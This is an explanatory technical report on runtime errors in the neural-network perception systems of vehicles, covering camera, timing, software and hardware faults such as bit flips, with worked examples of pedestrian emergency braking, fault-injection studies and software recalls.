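# Runtime errors in the machine-learning components of safety-critical vehicle systems and how their handling is assured

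## What a runtime error in a vehicle's perception system is

A vehicle's perception system uses sensor data to determine which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images now do much of this work. A runtime error is a wrong, late or missing result caused by something going wrong while the system is operating. The cause is called a runtime fault, and it may be a flipped bit in memory, a camera frame that arrives late or a software process that crashes. A model error, by contrast, is a wrong answer that a network gives on valid input while running as designed, which happens because no training is perfect.

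Either error can kill in automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which applies the brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a report from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), such systems cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. The effect is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

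The running example in this report is a car with a forward-facing camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians and can trigger emergency braking. The car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and its computer processes 20 frames per second, or one every 50 ms. The car therefore moves about 0.69 m between frames.

Manufacturers seldom publish the inner design of such systems, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) fully documents SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK combines the camera with a radar and starts to examine camera images once the radar data indicate a collision in less than four seconds. In four seconds, the example car travels 55.6 m towards a standing pedestrian and the camera records 80 frames. Losing one of those frames makes little difference. If a fault blanks the detector for one second, the detector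 misses 20 frames and the car travels 13.9 m, a quarter of the margin.

### From light to brake signal

Light enters the camera through a lens and a colour filter and falls on an image sensor, which converts it into numbers. The filter is a mosaic, so each pixel of this raw image records only one colour. *MVP* (2026), a paper on real-time vision pipelines, describes how a serial link then carries the raw image to the main computer's system-on-chip, a single chip that combines several kinds of processor. An image signal processor on the chip converts the raw image into a colour picture, which usually goes into a frame buffer, a reserved area of the chip's main memory.

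The image signal processor already does part of the pre-processing by filling in the missing colours at each pixel and handling scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. Further steps normalise the brightness, remove noise and resize the picture. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that resizing is necessary because a full high-definition frame holds 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. SMIRK's camera delivers about a sixth as many pixels (752 × 480).

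The neural network then computes long sums of products, layer by layer. Each product is a weight (a number set during training and stored in memory) multiplied by a pixel value or a result from an earlier layer. SMIRK uses a network of the YOLO family, which divides the image into a grid. For each grid cell, the network outputs candidate bounding boxes (rectangles around possible objects), a confidence score for each box and a class such as "pedestrian".

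In production cars this arithmetic runs on a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for it. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) describes a driving computer with two main chips. Each has an eight-core general-purpose processor (CPU), an NPU and 24 GB of memory shared by the CPU and NPU. Two more chips only run neural networks. The NPUs run the networks, while the CPUs do the post-processing, fuse the results and coordinate the whole processing chain.

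Post-processing is needed because the network often outputs several overlapping boxes for one person. The software measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and removes redundant boxes. Tracking then links the boxes in successive frames to one object and estimates that object's position and path. Paterson and colleagues describe the store of tracked objects as a database of finite capacity, so the software must merge and discard entries as the car drives.

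SMIRK runs two more checks on a suspected pedestrian before it brakes. A second network tests whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the combined confidence is high enough, a brake module sends the braking signal, and SMIRK always brakes with full force.

Many systems divide these stages among separate programs. comma.ai's *How Does openpilot Work?* describes this division in openpilot, the company's open-source driving assistant. One process handles the cameras, another runs the main network, another plans, and a control process sends commands to the car 100 times a second. One process can therefore stop or fall behind while the others keep running on old data. openpilot also departs from the sequence above because its main network outputs a desired driving path directly, along with lane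 lines and the cars ahead.

A perception output must arrive on time to be correct. The production computer described above runs its main chain in a 100 ms cycle, during which the example car travels 1.4 m. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a limit of 90 ms for the control signal of a car driving at 40 km/h in a city. If an otherwise correct bounding box arrives half a second late, the example car has travelled another 7 m by then.

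### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers separate the cause of a problem from its effects. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise the definitions in ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles:

- A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail.
- An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one.
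- A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the chain for computing systems in general before the standard existed. It covers the many cases in which the chain stops early.

Suppose radiation flips one bit of a weight in the example car's memory. The flipped bit is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as no calculation uses the weight. When the network processes the next frame, the fault becomes active and produces an error, which is an intermediate result that differs from the correct one. The error may vanish, for instance if other data overwrite it or later layers do not use it. It may also spread through the layers until the detector fails, with no box in its output for a pedestrian who is plainly in view.

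The tracker receives the detector's output, so for the tracker that failure is an external fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) states the same rule for vehicles, that a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The tracker may bridge a gap of one frame with its earlier estimate, and the car then behaves correctly. If the gap lasts, the car does not brake. This failure of the whole function injures nobody on an empty road, so ISO treats only some failures as hazards, depending on the surroundings.

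Whether something is called an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. A missing bounding box is a failure of the detector, but only an error within the car as long as the car can still respond correctly. "Runtime error" refers to the wrong, late or missing result itself, at any stage of the pipeline.

Under ISO's classification, runtime faults can be random hardware faults or systematic faults, which come from design or specification and include every software fault. A programming mistake in the camera software may be present in every car of a model line from the day of sale but take effect only when the processor is overloaded. Avižienis and colleagues observe that such mistakes resemble temporary physical disturbances in practice, because engineers cannot reliably reproduce either.

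### One missed pedestrian, two causes

A pedestrian in a dark coat steps onto the road at dusk, and the example car does not brake. One possible cause is a model error. The hardware and software work correctly, but the training images contained few people in dark clothing. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes in uncommon ones, and that gaps in the training data add to the problem.

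The standards' term for the underlying weakness is functional insufficiency, a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the causal chain. A triggering condition, here the dark coat at dusk, activates the insufficiency. The network then produces an inadequate output, and the vehicle may behave dangerously.

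IIHS's tests show how much appearance alone can matter. IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy in different clothes and lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. On an unlit road with low beams, the Honda did not slow at all for a dummy in black, and the Mazda slowed by 30%. Neither slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs. IIHS did not establish why, so the results do not prove that training data were the cause, but they fit a design limit far better than a breakdown.

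In the other version of the event, the training set contained plenty of dark coats, and the network detects this pedestrian whenever its weights are intact. This time it misses the pedestrian because a hardware fault has corrupted one of the weights. The miss is a runtime error of the kind called silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault changes a result without causing a crash or an alarm.

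A single wrong bit can cause a runtime error in a perception system. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in the weights and intermediate results of three object-detection networks and compared the output with a fault-free run on the same images. In the worst cases, one flip removed about 90% of the correct detections in an image or added more than 100 false ones. The effect depended heavily on the bit's position. The networks stored each number in 32 bits, 23 of which hold the fraction, and flips among those 23 had no relevant effect. The damage came from the other bits, mainly those of the exponent, which sets a number's magnitude. Flipping the exponent's highest bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

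How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. A bit flip in an intermediate result disappears when the network processes the next frame, 50 ms later. A corrupted weight stays in memory and affects every frame until the software reloads the correct value. When Qutub and colleagues held one bit at 1 throughout a video sequence, the network continuously missed up to 64% of the objects it otherwise detected.

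Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more broadly to include rain, fog and glare, though they note that only hardware, calibration and software faults meet the strict ISO 26262 definition. If a perception system misses a pedestrian because of fog while its camera is working properly, the miss points to a functional insufficiency rather than a runtime fault.

### Basic terms of vehicle safety

The **automotive safety integrity level (ASIL)** expresses how strict the safety requirements on a function are. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines four levels, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). Engineers derive the level from the severity of the possible harm, the probability of a situation where it can occur, and the chance that the people involved can prevent it.

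A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It can be large even for a small function. For example, the method Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition requires 34 separate documents, data sets and other items.

The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a function, such as road type, weather and time of day. SMIRK's is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The scene with the dark coat at dusk is outside this domain, so a safety case for SMIRK supports no claim about it.

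**Driver assistance and automated driving.** With driver assistance, a person drives or supervises the system and is responsible for stepping in. openpilot, for example, uses a second camera and neural network to check that the driver is paying attention. In automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain. At the higher levels of automation, it must also handle its own faults, because no human has to be ready to take over.

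A driver can counteract some perception errors more easily than others. Borg and colleagues rated the controllability of a missed pedestrian as high, since the driver can still brake. They rated the controllability of ghost braking, an emergency stop for a pedestrian who is not there, as very low, because the driver cannot counteract it. A runtime fault that produces false detections can therefore be dangerous even when the driver is attentive.

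### Why the distinction matters in practice

Tests for one kind of error provide little evidence about the other. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians to train and test SMIRK's network across its operational design domain. They varied the person's appearance, speed, direction and distance, and reserved five of the eight appearances for testing. Such tests can reveal a model error, but they don't estimate how often memory corrupts a weight. Qutub and colleagues injected tens of thousands of random bit flips, which measures the effect of faults but not whether the intact network recognises enough pedestrians.

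Safety analyses therefore treat the two separately. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree for a camera-based emergency braking system. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, and this one shows insufficient model performance and random hardware failure as separate events. The analysis also assumes that the camera works and that image data arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. A performance requirement derived this way depends on those assumptions, which need a different kind of evidence to support them.

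The standards follow a similar division. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) assigns systematic faults and random hardware faults to ISO 26262, functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors to ISO 21448, and the safety of AI components to ISO/PAS 8800, which developers use alongside the other two.

A remedy for one kind of error does not fix the other either. If engineers respond to a corrupted weight by retraining the network on more pictures of dark coats, the new weights go into the same vulnerable memory. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped ones, would have protected the weight, but it would also have kept a badly trained network's weights unchanged.

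The work also often falls to different people. Abrecht and colleagues name system, machine-learning, data, test and safety engineers among those who must deal with a network's weaknesses. A runtime fault may instead be a matter for the designers of the chip, camera or operating system, who often work for another company. ISO 26262 requires carmakers and suppliers to divide their duties in a development interface agreement, but when the system misses a pedestrian and the cause is unknown, either party could be responsible under that agreement.

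## Faults in sensor data, timing and software

A pedestrian detector can fail at runtime even when its processor and memory are sound. The camera may deliver a corrupted image, a good image may arrive too late, or the software around the neural network may crash. Some of these faults leave a gap in the output that other software can easily detect. Others produce wrong output that looks normal, which is usually more dangerous.

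### Damaged images

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, worked out how each part of a vehicle camera can fail. They simulated 130 variants of these failures on photographs of city streets and ran six object detectors on the altered images. The table gives one detector's average precision at finding cars. The detector is ResNet50, and its average precision is high only if it finds most of the cars and reports few false ones.

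| Simulated fault | Average precision of ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Dark stripes from the image sensor (worse of 2 variants) | 84% |
| 500 dead pixels | 84% |
| Dirt on the lens or sensor (worst of 36) | 78% |
| Scratched or cracked lens (worst of 16) | 60% |
| Colours lost through a failed colour filter | below 10% |
| Colour fringes left uncorrected (worst of 4) | 7% |
| Raw image with colours not filled in | 0% |

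A dead pixel is a sensor cell that no longer responds, so every image has a dark or bright dot in the same place. Even 500 dead pixels lowered ResNet50's score by only four points. A stone thrown up by another car can crack the lens. The camera then still delivers images at the normal rate, but each has a line or web across it. The effect depends on where the crack lies and how much of the scene it covers.

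Failures in the colour filter and the image signal processor produce the worst scores. Without colour, four of the six detectors scored below 10% and a fifth stopped with an error, although a person easily recognises cars in a black-and-white photograph. This is probably because none of the detectors had trained on images with altered colours. Such a fault is hard to recognise from outside because frames arrive on time and the camera may report no problem, while the detector misses objects everywhere, as a badly trained network would.

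Ceccarelli and Secci also fed damaged images to a simulated car that steers by camera alone. They ran 150 drives for each of 17 faults and another 150 with clean images. The car had four collisions with clean images, five with one dead pixel and six with striped images. With completely black images, it still finished some drives on straight roads because it kept going and nothing was in its way, so a completed drive is weak evidence that the camera was working.

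Detector scores do not directly predict driving behaviour. In tests with a physical vehicle, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that the effect of a camera disturbance on the model was only a limited guide to how the vehicle then drove. The table above is useful for identifying faults that deserve attention, but it is little help in estimating how many crashes each would cause.

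### Lost calibration and disagreeing clocks

A car can misjudge where objects are, even when its camera images are perfect, if the camera's calibration is wrong. Calibration is the set of values that relates each pixel to a direction in the world. Possenti and colleagues name vibration and heat as causes of gradual drift in a sensor's position and orientation. After such drift, the network still draws a correct box around an object with high confidence, but software uses the outdated calibration to convert that box into a distance and gets the distance wrong.

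Many single-camera systems estimate distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road. If the example car's camera sits 1.4 m above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 m away are 2.7° below the horizontal. If the camera tips downward by half a degree and the software still uses the old calibration, the feet appear to be only 2.2° below the horizontal, and the software estimates a distance of 37 m. The error shrinks as the car approaches, to about 1 m at a distance of 12 m. An observer would see the car react slightly late to every pedestrian, whatever the lighting.

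Unsynchronized clocks cause a similar error in cars that combine a camera with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software must match each image with a laser scan from the same moment. If the clocks differ by 100 ms, the example car moves 1.4 m between the two measurements. If it is also turning at 20° per second, it rotates by 2°, which shifts the apparent position of a person 30 m away by about 1 m to the side. The box around the person in the camera image then no longer lines up with the lidar points, so the software may list the person as two objects or discard one of the detections.

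A timing mismatch can come from the sensor itself. Possenti and colleagues note that ageing circuits in a lidar can lose synchronisation, drop frames or stop the output. An engineer may recognise unsynchronised clocks by ghost objects that appear in bends and at speed but disappear when the car stops.

### Missing, blank and frozen images

If an image signal processor stops responding, the camera transmits nothing. The network then receives no new input and produces no new output, so any software that should receive a result every 50 ms can easily detect the gap.

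A failed shutter can make a camera image entirely black, but the camera still sends it on schedule. Given this image, the object-detection network usually returns an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty road. Software that checks only the list cannot distinguish the two cases, but a simple check of the image's brightness can.

A frozen image is worse because the old picture is sharp and well lit, and the network gives the same bounding boxes with the same high confidence each time. An image can freeze when the camera software fails to overwrite the frame buffer, so that the network keeps reading the same picture. Ceccarelli and Secci note that it can also freeze when the image signal processor stalls while correcting the distortion of a wide-angle lens.

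Suppose the image freezes when a stationary pedestrian is 30 m ahead of the example car. The car will reach the pedestrian in about 2.2 seconds.

- **If frames are missing**, the tracker can continue from its last estimate. It subtracts 0.69 m for each frame interval and after one second puts the pedestrian 16.1 m ahead, which is correct. The car can still brake.
- **If the frame is frozen**, the detector reports a pedestrian 30 m ahead every 50 ms. The distance never changes, so the tracker calculates a closing speed of zero. Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, and it becomes infinite. The car has no reason to brake.

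The frozen image also hides anyone who steps onto the road after it froze. SMIRK's check for images unlike its training data would probably not help, because the frozen image is an ordinary one. A rule that rejects implausible motion might help, because a pedestrian who stays 30 m ahead of this car would have to run at 50 km/h. Software can also catch the fault easily if each image keeps its original capture time, so the most dangerous case is an old image with a new timestamp.

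A frozen image does little harm if it lasts for one frame or the car is standing still. A single repeated message on the link between camera and computer also does little harm. The effect of a corrupted message depends on which part changed. A wrong brightness value looks like a dead pixel for one frame, while a wrong image width shifts every row and scrambles the picture. A wrong timestamp leaves the picture intact, but the software assigns its contents to the wrong moment.

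### Late, lost and reordered frames

A frame is late when its result arrives after the deadline set by the rest of the system. The network receives a valid image and interprets it correctly, but the scene has since changed. The delay may come from another task occupying the processor, a chip slowed by heat, or a congested data link.

If a result in the example car is 200 ms late and the software treats it as current, it places a stationary pedestrian too far away by

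13.9 m/s × 0.2 s = 2.8 m.

At a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², typical of a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs 12.1 m to stop. If the system starts braking when its estimated distance falls to 12.1 m, the true distance is 9.3 m, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

Software can compensate by subtracting the distance the car has travelled since the camera took the picture. This requires the capture time. If the main computer instead timestamps each frame on arrival, the software cannot account for any delay between the camera and the computer. Compensation also does not make the result arrive sooner. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the result is 200 ms late, the car travels 2.8 m before it can begin to respond, even if it then calculates the pedestrian's position correctly.

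Delays often grow with the number of objects in view. A YOLO network does about the same amount of computation for every image, but the amount in later steps varies. Removing duplicate boxes can require comparing every box with every other, which takes up to 190 comparisons for 20 boxes and 19,900 for 200. Tracking also takes longer when there are more people to follow. A system that meets its deadline on an open road may therefore miss it at a crossing crowded with pedestrians.

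Suppose a crowd raises the processing time in the example car from 45 to 55 ms per frame, while a new frame still arrives every 50 ms. If the software puts every frame in a queue, the delay grows by 5 ms with each one. After 40 frames, or 2.2 seconds, results arrive 200 ms later than they did at the start. If the software always takes the newest frame instead, it loses about one frame in eleven, but the delay stays bounded. For emergency braking, losing frames is usually preferable to a growing delay.

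How much loss a system tolerates depends on what it is doing. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) ran driving software on an embedded computer connected to a simulator. The computer received camera images ten times a second, and any frame that arrived too late for the perception model counted as dropped. The table shows how often the car completed its task when the software had separate perception, planning and control modules.

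| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

At ten frames a second, a 10% loss means one missing frame per second on average. This loss rate hardly affected vehicle following but spoiled almost half of the overtaking attempts. Losses that recur throughout a manoeuvre may be harmful even if a single lost frame is not.

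*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of perception error in 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. Delayed output significantly increased the odds of a collision, as did missed objects and blind regions. The other road users in the simulations were vehicles, so the size of the effect may differ for pedestrians.

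Frames can also arrive in the wrong order, for example when two parallel processes handle alternate frames and one falls behind. As the example car approaches a stationary pedestrian, successive frames might give distances of 30.0, 29.3 and 28.6 m. If the last two arrive in reverse order and the software assumes 50 ms between frames, the pedestrian seems to approach at about 28 m/s and then retreat at about 14 m/s. Each detection is correct, but the calculated speeds are wrong, and the car may brake suddenly for no reason or brake too late.

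Software that guards against old data can contain mistakes. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), which examines the open-source automated driving systems Apollo and Autoware, reproduces an example. The code correctly detected when a perception message was too old, but then deleted the signals from an external source instead, an error that was fixed by changing one variable name. Before the fix, the system kept using the outdated perception data and lost the external signals.

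### Crashes, memory, invalid numbers and versions

When a detection process crashes, its output stops, but the car can behave normally for a moment while other processes use the last list of objects it produced. A hang has the same effect, except that the process still appears to be running. A watchdog, a timer that expires unless the software keeps resetting it, can detect either fault.

**Memory exhaustion** takes longer to appear. A full high-definition colour frame occupies about 6.2 MB at one byte per colour value. If a bug leaves one frame in every thousand in memory, the example car loses about 450 MB per hour. With 2 GB free, it runs out of memory after about four and a half hours, so a one-hour test drive will not reveal the bug. The system may slow down before a request for memory fails or the operating system ends a process, which may not be the one with the bug. A restart clears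 the memory and removes the symptom, which makes the cause hard to find.

**Invalid numbers** can pass through a network without stopping it. NaN ("not a number") results from an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Infinity appears when a result is too large for its number format, and the largest finite value in the 16-bit format common in neural-network hardware is 65,504. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and almost any calculation with NaN gives NaN again. One invalid value in an early layer can therefore spread over much of the image.

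Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false, so what happens to a box with a NaN confidence depends on how the test is written. If the software keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.5, it drops the NaN box and may miss a real pedestrian. If it instead discards boxes with a confidence below 0.5, it keeps the NaN box. For valid numbers, the two rules differ only when the confidence is exactly 0.5.

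A NaN in the detector may disappear with the next image. A tracker, however, calculates each estimate from the previous one, so a position that has become NaN remains NaN until the software resets it. An observer would see one pedestrian disappear from the car's list of objects and not return, while others remain.

**Mismatched versions** of software components produce valid numbers with the wrong meaning. A new network may use 1 for "cyclist" and 2 for "pedestrian", while the old post-processing software assumes the reverse. The network may also receive brightness values from 0 to 255 when it expects values from 0 to 1. The software doesn't crash, but the car behaves as if its network were badly trained. A useful sign of a mismatch is that the problem starts with an update and affects every car with the same combination of versions.

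Some mismatches are more obvious. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated an image whose colours had not been filled in, and it came out at twice the normal height and width. One detector stopped with an error, while four others kept running but scored 0%.

### How often developers find such bugs

The best public counts of software bugs come from open-source projects. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs that developers of Apollo and Autoware had fixed by mid-2019. Of these, 81 prevented the software from building or installing correctly and 49 were mistakes in documentation, so about a quarter could not cause a runtime error on the road. The perception modules had 83 bugs, 55 of them in object detection.

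The remaining symptoms included 53 crashes, 3 hangs and 9 failures to capture camera images. Ten of the 15 memory bugs caused crashes. Only six bugs involved concurrency, the coordination of tasks that run at the same time, but these caused all three hangs. Of the 29 numerical bugs, only one caused a crash, while 14 led to wrong speed, steering, trajectory or position. This fits the pattern of invalid numbers, where the software keeps running and the error appears in the driving.

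Chen and colleagues later examined 1,331 bug fixes from the same two projects, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware, up to November 2023. Fixes to how data pass through the system made up 13.6% of those they classified, and configuration changes another 7.3%. Improvements to real-time processing accounted for 1.2% and concurrency fixes for 0.3%. The researchers also counted 30 fixes for memory problems.

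These figures do not show that timing faults are rare on the road. Both studies count repairs, and developers are unlikely to repair a fault they cannot reproduce. Chen and colleagues also left out fixes that changed more than one file. The two studies are not independent, since they cover the same projects, overlap in time and share authors.

Many openpilot bugs also occur outside the neural network. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 openpilot bugs, of which 31% concerned the interface with particular car models and 26% planning and control.

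Reports from vehicles in service seldom identify the faulty part. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff report incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Staff typically report only that the truck stopped unexpectedly or failed to change its operating state. The cause may be a sensor, a delay between modules or a wrong configuration value, even though the trouble first appears in the driving software. The reported time can be several minutes late, but an automated log search needs to locate the fault to within a few seconds.

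### Recalls with a runtime cause

In one recall, a communication fault led to false braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing with the US road safety agency NHTSA, the company released a software update on 23 October 2021 to drivers testing its driver-assistance software. The update could break communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from a mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran "less consistently than expected".

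Irregular running could produce negative velocities for detected objects when other vehicles were nearby, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla does not explain how irregular running led to negative velocities. Missing or reordered frames are one possible explanation, since swapping two frames can make a car that is pulling away seem to approach. The driver heard a chime and saw a warning, but only when the false braking occurred.

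Customers began to report the problem the next morning. Within hours Tesla stopped the update and, on affected cars, switched off the two functions or restored earlier software. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening and began to distribute a correction on 25 October. The company received 39 reports that were or might be related and knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla first gave the number of affected vehicles as 11,704, then raised it to 11,728 in the amended filing of December 2021. By 12 November all of them had the corrected software.

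This systematic fault took effect only after a particular sequence of events, which is probably why pre-release testing missed it. The remedy restored communication between the chips, and the filing does not mention retraining the networks.

Recalls in 2026 involved a simpler failure. In August, FCA US's *Statement* announced the recall of an estimated 848,511 Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles because radio software could prevent the rear-view camera image from appearing. CBS News' *Stellantis recalls nearly 850,000 vehicles in U.S. over rearview camera issue* reported another 107,000 affected vehicles outside the United States. In September, WFTV's *Recall alert* (2026) reported a recall of more than 239,000 Ram 1500 trucks, also for a rear-view camera problem in the radio software.

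These recalls concern a display for the driver and involve no neural network. A driver who shifts into reverse and sees no picture can use the mirrors, as FCA US advises. If a pedestrian detector loses its image, however, the driver may not find out until the car fails to brake.

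## Faults in processors and memory

A hardware fault can also make a pedestrian detector fail, even when the image is perfect and arrives on time. The chip stores weights, pixel values and intermediate results as bits, and a fault can change any of them while the software keeps running normally.

### How hardware faults arise

Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last.

- **Transient faults** occur once and leave the circuit undamaged. A memory cell may lose its value, for example, but store the next one correctly.
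- **Permanent faults** stay in the circuit. A common form is a stuck bit, which remains 0 or 1 whatever the software writes to it.
- **Intermittent faults** come from a lasting weakness but appear only under certain conditions, such as heat or particular input data.

Radiation is the best-known cause of transient faults. About 13 neutrons from the atmosphere pass through each square centimetre at sea level every hour, and one that strikes a transistor can flip a stored bit. A strike can also cause a brief current pulse in a logic circuit, which does harm only if a storage element captures it. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names very low operating voltage as another cause of flipped bits in main memory.

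Radiation rarely causes an error in any one chip. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives a rate of about one error every three to four years for a modern graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations in parallel. But if ten million cars with such a chip were on the road at any given moment, they would have 7,000 to 9,000 errors a day in total, many of them harmless.

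Permanent faults can arise during manufacturing. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 of every million processors in Google's data centres prove defective after passing the manufacturer's tests, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 of every million cause silent data corruption. In tests of processors with known defects, the median chip gave about one wrong output per 1,200 hours, more than 20 times the rate given above for radiation. These figures are for data-centre chips and may not hold for a car's computer.

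Such defects are hard to diagnose. When Google returned selected chips to their makers for analysis, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases. Many of these faults are probably intermittent. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-PRISM* that a slightly degraded transistor or wire delays a signal. If the signal must arrive within 1.00 nanosecond and takes 1.02, the circuit stores a wrong value. At another temperature or voltage, the signal may take 0.98 nanoseconds and the result is correct. A car's computer could therefore pass every test in a cool workshop even though it fails on a hot motorway.

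Ageing produces the same kind of delay. Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, describe four mechanisms. Electric charge gets trapped in a transistor's insulating layer, fast-moving electrons damage that layer, and the insulation eventually breaks down. In the wiring, the current gradually displaces metal atoms until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour. The usual formula for the mean time to failure of a wire is

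MTTF = (A / Jⁿ) × exp(Eₐ / kT),

where J is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, and A and n constants that depend mainly on the material. The activation energy Eₐ is 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts for copper. With these values, raising the temperature from 85 to 105 °C shortens the expected life to between a quarter and an eighth.

According to Babu and colleagues, the likelihood of failure rises significantly after 7 to 10 years of operation, while vehicles typically last more than 15. A private car is driven for only a small part of that time, about 5,500 hours in 15 years at one hour a day. Wear is probably a more pressing problem for robotaxis, which may drive most of the day.

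### Masked, detected and silent faults

A hardware fault can have three outcomes. It is masked if the program's output stays correct. It is detected if the program crashes or hangs, or if the hardware raises an alarm. If the program finishes normally with a wrong output, the result is silent data corruption.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, measured crashes, hangs and silent corruption in neural networks running on two generations of Nvidia GPUs in a neutron beam. The beam was nearly a billion times as intense as natural radiation, and the tests represented more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption for all the networks tested, which the researchers attribute to the many points at which the GPU and the main processor must synchronise.

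Silent corruption is often harmless to a detector. For example, a confidence score may change from 0.91 to 0.90 while the bounding box stays in place. With error-correcting memory switched on, 21% of silent corruptions in the YOLOv3 detector changed what it detected when it used 16-bit numbers, and 27% when it used 32-bit numbers. For the older and simpler YOLOv1, on the older GPU, the share was 61%.

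The same fault can have different effects from frame to frame. If a corrupted weight responds only to a pattern found on pedestrians, it may have no effect when the road is empty but cause the system to miss a person who steps out.

### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is

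± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The weight 0.5 equals 1 × 2⁻¹, so its fraction is 0 and its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. The table shows what happens if one bit flips.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
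| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Consider a weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Its lowest fraction bit is worth 2⁻²³, which the exponent halves, so flipping that bit changes the weight by 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent field, raising it from 126 to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by a fixed factor, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. From the lowest bit to the highest, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4 × 10⁹, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10³⁸, so a flip can make a number extremely large or nearly zero.

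Trained weights usually lie close to zero, and every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. This explains why Qutub and colleagues found that when a bit flip made a weight large enough to produce many false detections, it was almost always a flip of that bit.

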